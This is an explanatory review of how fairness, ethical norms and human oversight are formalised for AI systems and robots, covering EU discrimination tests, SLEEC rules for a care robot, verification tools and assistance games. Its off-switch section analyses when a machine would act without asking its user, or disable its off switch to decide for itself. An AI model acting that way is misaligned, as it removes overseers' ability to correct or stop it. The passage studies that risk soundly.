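European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse on a protected ground such as sex or ethnicity, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify an indirectly discriminatory rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. Counterfactual fairness comes closest to the legal test for direct discrimination. Comparing group outcomes is relevant to whether a rule disadvantages a protected group, but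 none of the fairness criteria covers whether the rule is justified.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that no single metric can settle discrimination cases. Judges decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how large a disparity is too large and what evidence counts. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and consider the flexibility intentional and desirable.

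Even a simple comparison leaves room for judgment. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The European Court of Justice said that the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the requirement. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, and the Court considered the difference too small to show indirect discrimination. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not meet it, so women were 38% more likely than men to lack protection. Someone would have to choose between these comparisons and set a threshold before a program could apply the test.

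In *Schnorbus*, the Court found without statistics that a German rule disadvantaged women. The rule favoured job applicants who had done military service, and only men had to serve, so the disadvantage was obvious. Wachter and colleagues think such intuitions will often fail with algorithms, which can disadvantage people through patterns nobody would notice.

Where courts do use statistics, Wachter and colleagues find two tests. Let $D$ be the protected group's share of the people whom a rule disadvantages, and $A$ its share of those whom it advantages:

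$$\text{Demographic disparity: } D > A \qquad\qquad \text{Negative dominance: } D > 50\% > A$$

Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees cuts the pay of all 10 black employees. Under negative dominance, there is a disparity only if black employees are more than half of those whose pay is cut, so the company can avoid one by also cutting the pay of 10 white employees. To avoid demographic disparity, it would have to cut everyone's pay. Negative dominance therefore gives smaller groups less protection, and Wachter and colleagues urge courts to abandon it.

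### A statistic for the court

Unlike error rates and predictive value, neither test requires anyone to know the correct decision. This is an advantage because an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and a court never learns whether the people it detained would have appeared in court.

Wachter and colleagues propose a refinement, *conditional demographic disparity*, as standard evidence in cases about automated systems. It compares $D$ and $A$ among people who share some attribute $R$, so the test becomes $D_R > A_R$. In an invented example, an employer's software selects people for two kinds of job:

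| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Office | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Total | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Overall, women make up 30% of the applicants hired and 59% of those rejected. This disparity disappears within each kind of job, because women are 20% of both hired and rejected applicants for warehouse jobs and 80% of both for office jobs.

This may clear the employer if the applicants freely chose where to apply. But if its advertisements steered women towards the office jobs, conditioning on the job hides the discrimination. The statistic cannot determine which attributes are legitimate to condition on. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the courts and set no threshold, because they want to standardise the evidence but not the verdict. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that both fairness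 metrics and the Court's reasoning often leave their normative assumptions implicit. If a table states its conditions, the parties can at least dispute them.

It still covers only outcomes. Aizenberg and van den Hoven repeat the warning from Selbst and colleagues that fairness can also be procedural. An applicant who is never told why she was rejected may have a complaint even if every disparity is zero.

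An engineer can turn the proposal into a requirement that the software report $D_R$ and $A_R$ every three months for each protected group and each kind of job. This requires data on ethnicity or religion, which many people would rather not give an employer. Randomised response could hide individual answers, but in the company with 110 employees, ten of whom are black, its estimate of the number of black employees would have a standard error of about nine. The smaller a group is, the harder it is to detect discrimination against it without knowing who its members are.

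## How are norms turned into rules that a machine can be checked against?

A robot that works in someone's home needs rules for many ordinary situations, and most people who know what those rules should contain are not logicians. SLEEC rules let lawyers, ethicists, carers and users write norms in something close to English. Each rule also has an exact meaning, so software can check the rules against one another and then check the robot's design against them.

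*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with five stages: listing the robot's capabilities, eliciting rules, checking the rules, implementing them, and verifying the design. The example is ALMI, a prototype care robot with an arm, which helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Future users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its two tasks, which are helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling for support after a fall or in a fire. If the team cannot complete a stage, even by going back to earlier ones, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count that as a good outcome because it prevents the use of a robot that would violate norms.

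### From a principle to a rule

The list of capabilities contains events and measures. An event, such as HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport, happens at an instant. A measure is a value the robot can look up, such as humanAssents, which is true if the user agrees to a call. Capabilities and norms affect each other. A camera that can detect a fall raises a question about privacy, and a duty of care is useless if the robot cannot contact anyone. The robot could call for help without checking for assent, but that capability was included because of ethical frameworks.

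To elicit rules, stakeholders start from principles, choose a proxy for each, and match the proxy to a capability. For autonomy, the proxy is assent, which the robot checks by voice recognition. They then write rules in this format, where square brackets mark optional parts:

```
name  when trigger [and condition] then response [within time]
      unless condition [then other response]
```

The trigger is an event, and the conditions refer to measures. The response is an event that must happen or, if preceded by "not", must not happen. Each "unless" clause is a defeater. If several defeaters hold, the last one applies, and if it has no response of its own, the rule no longer applies.

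*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule with two defeaters, for a robot that helps people dress. If the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot must open them within 60 seconds. If she is underdressed, it must refuse within 30 seconds. But if she is highly distressed, it must still open them. The language also has an "otherwise" clause for what to do when a deadline passes, and it requires a time limit on every prohibition so that no rule can disable a capability permanently.

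ALMI's sample rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents | no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

### A smoke alarm after a fall

Each of these rules looks sensible by itself. To find out whether the robot can obey all of them, one needs their exact meaning, which Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define in a version of first-order logic. With times in minutes, and slightly simplified, R2 and R3 become:

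$$\begin{aligned}
\text{R2:}\quad & \text{Smoke}(s) \rightarrow \exists t\,[\,s \le t \le s+2 \,\wedge\, \text{Call}(t)\,]\\
\text{R3:}\quad & \text{Fall}(f) \wedge \text{assents}(f) \rightarrow \exists t\,[\,f \le t \le f+4 \,\wedge\, \text{Call}(t)\,]\\
& \text{Fall}(f) \wedge \neg\text{assents}(f) \rightarrow \neg\exists t\,[\,f \le t \le f+4 \,\wedge\, \text{Call}(t)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1. R2 requires a call between minutes 1 and 3, while R3 forbids any call until minute 4, so the robot cannot follow both rules. The same happens whenever the alarm follows the fall by two minutes or less. If the alarm comes later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet R2's deadline.

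Calinescu and colleagues solve this by shortening the ban to one minute, so there is always time for a call when an alarm follows the fall. (Their prose gives the ban's original length as three minutes, but the rule has four.) A defeater for smoke would not work, because the robot evaluates defeaters at the moment of the trigger, and smoke that starts a minute after the fall would not lift a ban already in force.

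The rules can still conflict when the alarm sounds before the user refuses help. Suppose the robot delays the call, as R2 allows, and the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm. The shortened ban runs for the next minute, but R2's deadline is only 30 seconds away. This is still a conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid it, but R2 does not require that. Shortening the ban further would make the conflict rarer but would not remove it.

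### When the user cannot answer

R3 has a more dangerous fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so humanAssents is false for her, just as it is for someone who says no. The rule therefore bans the robot from calling for help in the four minutes after she collapses, and never requires a call after that. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restrictiveness because the rule prevents the robot from doing part of its job.

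They add a new measure, userResponsive, and apply the ban only to users who are responsive and do not assent. The repaired rule, R3', includes both changes:

| After a fall, the user | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

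After this repair, the team has to return to the first stage because the robot now needs a way to detect responsiveness. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning system to recognise a reply.

R3' protects a refusal less than R3 did. Once the minute is over, it neither requires nor forbids a call. A robot that called for support after 61 seconds would comply, even if the user had just repeated that she wanted to be left alone. The stakeholders may accept this, but they cannot use the tools to decide whether waiting one minute shows enough respect for a refusal.

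### From the rule to the robot

In the implementation stage, engineers connect each event and measure to sensors, dialogue and control software. They also label situations in the training data as complying with or violating the rules, and add *guardrails*, programs that monitor the robot while it runs and block forbidden actions.

Calinescu and colleagues describe ALMI's guardrail in a way that does not match R3'. They say that after a fall it blocks emergency calls unless the user assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This omits the condition that the user be responsive, so the guardrail would again block the call for an unconscious user. It also omits the one-minute limit. It adds a priority for smoke alarms that is not in the written rules and would remove the remaining conflict between R2 and R3'. The description is only a summary, but a programmer who worked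 from it would bring back the fault that the previous stage had repaired. Any informal restatement carries this risk, so it is safer to generate the guardrail from the rule itself.

To verify a robot's control software, engineers draw it in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into a mathematical model. A program called a *model checker* then examines every behaviour the model allows. If a behaviour breaks a rule, the model checker prints the sequence of events that broke it, called a counterexample trace.

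Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it attends to an emergency. The checker finds a trace in which the robot tells the user that it is mealtime and goes to fetch the ingredients, and the user then falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to confirm that she consents and call for support, so the call comes five minutes after the fall, when the rule allows only four. A tester might never have tried a fall at exactly this point in the cooking.

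### What each method can find

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into tock-CSP, a *process algebra*, which is a notation for describing systems as patterns of events. The event "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. Their tool checks each pair of rules for conflict and redundancy. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both, and one is redundant if obeying the other always means obeying it too. They also use tock-CSP to verify designs against the rules. A design conforms to a rule if, for every trace of the design, the rule allows a trace with the same relevant events, in the same order, at the same times and with the same values of the measures. The robot may do other things between those events.

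Feng and colleagues translate the whole set of rules at once and use a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a situation in which given formulas are all true. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, does not examine designs of the robot, but it can find more kinds of fault in the rules. If $\mathcal{L}(R)$ is the set of all traces that obey the rules $R$, then:

- A rule $r$ is *redundant* if dropping it allows nothing new, so $\mathcal{L}(R \setminus r) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(R)$.
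- The rules are *over-restrictive* if no trace that obeys them achieves a stated purpose $p$, so $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(p) = \emptyset$.
- They are *insufficient* if some trace obeys them and still contains a stated concern $c$, so $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$.
- A *situational conflict* exists if the robot can reach a point where it has broken no rule but can no longer avoid breaking one.

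Some faults appear only when one considers several rules together. Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second requires it to signal, as soon as it gets the request, that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

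Rules can also be over-restrictive in combination. If a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, it will be gone within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot serve the purpose of keeping the user company for half an hour.

When the checker finds a contradiction, it also produces a proof, which the tool traces back to the clauses responsible. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), the tool then presents the diagnosis in a form that stakeholders can read. However, the search finds situational conflicts only where one rule directly blocks the response that another requires, so an empty report does not guarantee that there are none.

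### How well the checks have worked

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their method on a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. Five experts in fields such as law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote most of the rules, and the researchers added some of their own.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
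| Rules left after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against a design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules that the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts confirmed that all the conflicts and redundancies were real, but many had a mundane cause. For example, the dressing robot's conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. The designs also violated some rules. The drone flew home whenever its battery ran critically low, although a rule required it to sound an alarm instead if a person was nearby and the air was very hot. For the dressing robot, an engineer had added a one-minute deadline for calling support, which conflicted with a rule that gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt at dressing. The checker could show that the deadline and the rule were incompatible, but an expert had to decide that the rule should take priority.

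Checking the dressing robot's rules for conflicts and redundancies took up to about 38 minutes on a powerful server. With all the deadlines four times as long, it took over five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set of rules did not finish within six hours. Longer deadlines mean more tocks, and the measures can change at every tock, so the number of cases to check grows very fast.

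Feng and colleagues' larger evaluation covered 233 rules from nine projects, including a hospital triage system, a drone that treats diseased trees, and ALMI. The eight stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute per project on a laptop and found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. These total 68, though the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders rejected six further warnings about insufficiency as spurious.

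More than half of the real problems were gaps, where a robot could follow every rule and still do something the stakeholders had listed as a concern. They added a rule in 60% of the repairs. They also had to discuss whether some of the listed items should count as concerns, such as a patient's ability to disconnect the sensors that monitor her health.

All eight stakeholders co-authored the paper, although they worked separately from the people who built the tool, and there was no control group. They had reviewed the rules by hand before the tool ran, yet it still found 20 conflicts, each arising only in narrow circumstances that a reader could easily miss. The evaluation is good evidence that the tool finds faults that careful people overlook, but much weaker evidence that outsiders would find it easy to use.

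### An agent that weighs its options

SLEEC rules prescribe a response to each situation, whereas an older line of work by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues has the machine choose using an order of priorities. Their paper *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) addresses complex ethical decisions that go beyond whether to obey a rule. Their agent, ETHAN, receives possible plans from a planning program, each labelled with the ethical principles it would affect, and ranks the plans by a policy that orders the principles. They verified that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018).

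*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a similar proof for a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. The robot ranks its options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third. Dennis and Fisher used the laws as a test case, despite their well-known shortcomings. Under each law, one option in a pair is better than the other or the two are equal. The checker went through every combination of these comparisons for two and three options. It confirmed that the robot chooses an option that violates the third law only if all the others violate the first or second.

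The checker in this work examines the agent's actual program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) contrasts this with checking a model, which may differ from the program that runs. Checking the program itself avoids errors from mismatches like the one between R3' and its guardrail. The proof still does not check the labels on the options, so if the robot wrongly predicts that an option will keep the person safe, it can make a terrible choice without violating the property.

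The priorities can also be wrong, even when they look harmless. Dennis and Fisher built a smart home that reasoned by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When fire broke out at night, the home had to switch on the lights so people could see to leave. That made a slightly bad consequence the means to a good one, which the principle forbids, so the home did not evacuate anyone.

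The designers discovered this when they tried to prove that the home always evacuates people in a fire. They could not agree on a repair at the time, but now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, and not as a means to anything. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval is not enough, since many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem. They recommend proving both that the agent applies its priorities correctly and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios. The scenarios play the same role as the concerns and purposes in LEGOS-SLEEC, and they require people who already know the right answer.

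### Tracing a conflict back to a value

When two rules conflict, people need to know why each exists before they can decide which should give way. Silva Junior and colleagues automatically generate SLEEC rules from goals that help explain them, because each goal records a principle and its proxy. In their network of body sensors, the goal of obtaining consent has autonomy as its principle and consent or assent as the proxy.

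LEGOS-SLEEC checked the generated rules and found a conflict between a patient's consent and the monitoring of her health. The conflict arises when she switches from full to partial tracking while the system is monitoring her outdoors. One rule requires outdoor monitoring to be under way within 300 seconds of its start, while another forbids it once the new consent applies. The system can neither continue nor stop without breaking a rule. Because both rules can be traced to goals, the stakeholders can see that they are choosing between her control over her data and the monitoring of her health.

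The generation of rules does not check whether a goal's own formula is right. The consent goal is meant to restrict monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised, and its formula is

$$\forall s:\ (\text{ConsentStatus} = \text{Full} \,\wedge\, s \notin \text{Authorised}) \rightarrow \neg\text{Monitor}(s)$$

for every sensor $s$. Read literally, it restricts nothing when consent is partial, which is when the patient most needs the restriction. Other goals in the model deal with partial tracking, so the system as a whole may still respect her choice, but this formula does not match the sentence it formalises.

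### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Verifying a robot before use requires a model of it, which may be out of date or too large to check. A separate program can instead apply the rules while the robot operates. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built one for a humanoid robot that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). The program reads the current conditions, works out which obligations apply and instructs the robot to carry them out.

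One of its nine rules concerns training sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she has done fewer repetitions than planned, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to continue. If the exercises have caused her physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. As in ALMI's rules, the last defeater that holds takes precedence.

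The researchers ran 750 tests with random conditions, and the program chose the expected obligation every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is negligible for a robot that talks to patients. In further tests with invented sets of rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which matters little for sets of realistic size.

De Sanctis and colleagues take the 750 matches as evidence that the program is effective at enforcing ethical principles. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the tests show only that the program applies the rules correctly, not that the rules are good. The tests also simulated the robot's perception. The researchers demonstrated the training rule on the real humanoid, but the prototype does not yet implement time limits. It could not enforce ALMI's smoke alarm rule, for example, which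 is mostly a deadline.

A separate enforcement program makes rules easy to change, and some researchers think they will have to change often. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that designers cannot fix all ethical preferences in advance because they differ between people and shift with the situation. They propose that designers instead specify how a system learns and negotiates preferences within legal and safety limits. The proposal is still a research agenda. It would also require someone to repeat the checks for conflicts after each rule change, possibly while the robot is at work in the patient's home, because a proof that the old rules were free of conflict does not cover new ones.

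### What a proof about a model leaves unproved

The proofs about ALMI assume that the values of its measures are correct. In the SLEEC language, a measure is a query whose answer is always available at once, but asking a person on the floor whether she wants help takes time, and she may be confused or hard to understand. Suppose the robot mistakes an unconscious user for a responsive one because she groans. R3' then bans a call for a minute and never requires one. The proof that the robot obeys R3' remains valid, because the robot followed the rule for the values it had. In Jackson's scheme, the accuracy of the sensors is an assumption about the world, which a proof about the machine does not cover.

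Better proofs about perception are hard to obtain because perception usually relies on machine learning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, notes that systems based on explicit symbols are often easier to verify, but learned ones usually scale better. In one of its cases, engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm that captures space debris and tested the arm in simulation and on physical equipment. Hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation. Monitoring programs caught faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, which is a reason to keep checking a system after it has passed verification.

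A design can also pass every applicable check when few of the rules apply to it. Getir Yaman and colleagues compared the drone's design with two of its nine remaining rules and the dressing robot's with five of its sixteen, because the other rules referred to capabilities the designs lacked. The gap was innocent in this study because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine future versions of the machines. In a commercial product, a report that "all applicable rules hold" could hide that most of the rules did not apply.

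A proof covers only the rules that people have written, and Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every circumstance. R3' still misses a case. If a user falls, refuses help while conscious and passes out two minutes later, the robot has already applied the defeater, and the rule never requires it to call anyone. LEGOS-SLEEC could show that the rules allow this if the team entered the case as a concern. The team would first have to think of the case and add an event for losing consciousness, which is not on the robot's list of capabilities.

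## How is the human part of the system specified?

The rules for the ALMI robot mention its user only as a source of events and answers, such as a fall, a refused call or a failure to reply. They leave out what her carer must do when the robot calls for support, and how likely a tired carer is to miss the call. A specification of the whole hybrid system needs some model of these people. The model can state what they are obliged to do, how they will probably behave, or how the machine should act when their wishes are unknown.

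### Commitments between people and software

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose running such teams on explicit commitments. They write $C(x, y, r, u)$ if $x$ commits to $y$ that $u$ will come about if $r$ holds. When a coding agent submits a change to a program, for example, a testing agent owes it test results. People take on commitments too. If the human team lead says that she will review the change in the next 24 hours, a language model translates her words into

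$$C(\text{TeamLead}, \text{CodingAgent}, \text{ChangeSubmitted}, \text{ReviewWithin24h})$$

If she misses the deadline, the software creates a second commitment, such as passing the review to somebody else.

This notation records both parties, like Markovich's formula for a duty owed to someone. But the party with the claim is a program, which has no interests that a late review could harm. The duty therefore matters only because of the people who rely on the program. The translation may also change what the team lead promised. Her 24 hours began when she spoke, but the formula seems to start them when the agent submits its change. If the agent submits ten hours later, she has 14 hours left by her own words and 24 by the formula.

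A person may be unable to fulfill all their commitments properly, even if each one is reasonable. Dam and colleagues imagine a few people working with tens or even hundreds of agents. If 50 agents each submit one change a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the team lead would have to review changes for nearly 17 hours a day. She could meet every commitment by approving changes she has barely read, and no violation would appear in the log.

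Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow *span of control*, the management research term for the number of workers one manager can handle, and consider it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. They also hold that delegating a task should transfer authority as well as responsibility. The formula for the team lead does not specify whether she may reject a change. Dam and colleagues have built the core of their individual agents but have not yet built the commitment mechanism or run the studies with developers.

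### People as probabilities

A commitment specifies what a person should do, but to predict the system's behavior, a designer also needs to know how likely the person is to do it. The simplest model gives each human action a fixed probability. If two carers each answer 90% of a robot's calls, and they miss calls independently, at least one of them answers 99% of the calls. The 99% figure is too high if both carers sleep at night, because they will then tend to miss the same calls.

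Fixed probabilities fail badly for oversight. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that if a person's decision to stop a machine has nothing to do with whether its action is good, the machine gains nothing by asking her. Her intervention is then like a lightning strike. They therefore also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If an action is worth $U$ to her, she allows it with probability

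$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more random choices. With $\beta = 10$, she wrongly blocks an action worth +10 about 27% of the time, and wrongly allows one worth −20 about 12% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a very simple kind of error, and it may not match the errors made by people who supervise machines. A carer who has approved 500 harmless requests in a row could be least attentive when a dangerous one arrives.

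### A machine that is unsure what its user wants

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine have the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. They share a reward function $R$ with a parameter $\theta$ that the machine cannot observe, and the solution is the pair of strategies that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of $\theta$ and revises them as it observes the human.

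Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game of this type to study when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. Suppose a care robot could throw away a pile of old papers. It gives a probability of 0.6 to their being rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the user. With probability 0.4 they include letters she treasures, and clearing them is worth −20. The robot has three options:

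- *Act alone.* This is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$.
- *Stop.* This is worth 0.
- *Defer*, which means asking her and clearing the papers only if she agrees. If she always judges correctly, this is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

Deferring is better than stopping by 6 and better than acting alone by 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who always judges correctly is never worse than stopping or acting alone, and is strictly better as long as the machine considers both a good and a bad result possible. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working even without a rule about the switch.

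People make mistakes, however. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the papers are, deferring is worth

$$6(1-e) - 8e = 6 - 14e$$

Above an error rate of 3/7, or about 43%, the robot does better to leave the papers alone. The limit falls quickly if the robot is more confident that they are rubbish:

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays up to an error rate of |
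|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last two rows, a robot whose user exceeds the limit clears the papers without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the person has limited rationality, a machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is a poor remedy because it also makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to the machine. They also note that a machine with other ways to learn what the person wants might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

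The game has a more basic fault as a specification of rights, because it makes the user's say over her own papers depend on the robot's estimate of her judgment. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a claim that others leave her letters alone, and she does not lose it by being forgetful. To protect this claim, a designer has to add it as a limit that the robot's calculation cannot override. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Someone has to decide which users are in the toddler's position, and the game assumes this has already been decided.

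Until recently, assistance games were too small for practical use. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies typically allowed about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the person and machine together achieve at least about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy, and no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, and few users of a care robot will do so.

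*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how a machine should interpret a person's action also depends on what she would have done in other circumstances. When the user silently watches the robot pick up the papers, her silence indicates approval only if she would have objected to losing her letters.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard in 2018 that does not rely on a model of the user's choices. They hold that a system is under *meaningful human control* only if it meets two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) states as follows:

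- *Tracking.* The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of its abilities and possible effects, so that its behaviour can be traced back to that person.

To satisfy the tracking condition, a system's response to moral reasons must be demonstrable and verifiable, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), so good behaviour by luck is not enough. Testing this requires a list of reasons. For partly automated cars, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes four levels: moral reasons such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. A system can respond perfectly to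 the nearer reasons and fail on the more distant ones, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns. For example, a car that carries out every wish of a driver in a hurry may ignore the city's reasons for slowing traffic near a school.

*Meaningful human control* breaks the conditions down into four properties that developers can act on:

1. The designers define the situations in which the system may morally operate and build in ways to keep it there.
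2. People and machine have compatible pictures of each other and of their surroundings.
3. People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
4. Every action of the machine links to at least one person who is aware of being responsible.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) turned parts of the last three properties into questions and measurements. In a driving simulator, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic in a car that steered itself. On each of eight automated trips, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. After each trip, drivers rated, among other things, whether they had felt sufficiently in control. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measured behaviour, such as reaction time and force on the steering wheel.

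The data confirmed only one prediction: the less the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the more the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. But the car followed a recorded path and could not adapt to the driver, so a manufacturer could improve this rating just by making the steering gentler. Drivers who felt more in control reacted more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 15 tests and 24 people, that result may be due to chance. Still, the study does not support using drivers' feeling of control as a proxy for their actual control.

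### Do human overseers catch errors?

The same experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. In one, the driver and the automation steered together continuously. In the other, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied enough force, and resumed later. Drivers who steered continuously reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. This suggests that people catch errors better if they have something to do. But George and colleagues had told the drivers to expect failures, and one occurred on every trip in less than two minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how a driver would react after a year without failures.

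*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies in other fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creative tasks. It also tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the person and improve it otherwise. Suppose software is right in 90% of cases, a caseworker in 80%, and the two together in 85%. The caseworker has corrected some of the software's errors but has also overruled it when it was right.

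Even a measured error rate can be misleading, because some mistakes are worse than others. In the papers' example, a user who agrees to everything is wrong 40% of the time, which is below the limit of 43%. But all her mistakes are approvals of harmful actions, the worse kind, so asking her is worth −2, the same as not asking. A specification of oversight therefore needs separate limits for harmful actions that the overseer allows and good actions that she blocks.

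Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean making a system look safe by mentioning a "human in the loop". The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, whose operator receives sensor data and sends instructions back. They find no such loop in most automated decision systems, where the phrase obscures what the person can see or change. They quote Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Laws that apply only to fully automated decisions also create an incentive to involve someone in name only.

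*Humanwashing* contains no new experiment, and its argument still leaves room for useful human review. A person who hears a benefits claimant may learn of circumstances that the form doesn't cover. But a requirement that "a person reviews each refusal" is too weak, because a click satisfies it. A benefits office could specify what the reviewer sees, how long she has and whether she can change the result. It could also mix test cases with known errors into her work. If she approves 90 out of 100 wrong refusals, the office knows that her review is mostly a formality.

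### Requirements for monitoring workers

Such tests require monitoring the overseer, and closer cooperation usually requires monitoring people more. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) distinguishes systems where a person makes key decisions, systems that a person supervises and can take over, and teams in which people and machines pursue shared goals. A machine in such a team may need to track its human partner's location, and perhaps her heart rate to estimate whether she is tired.

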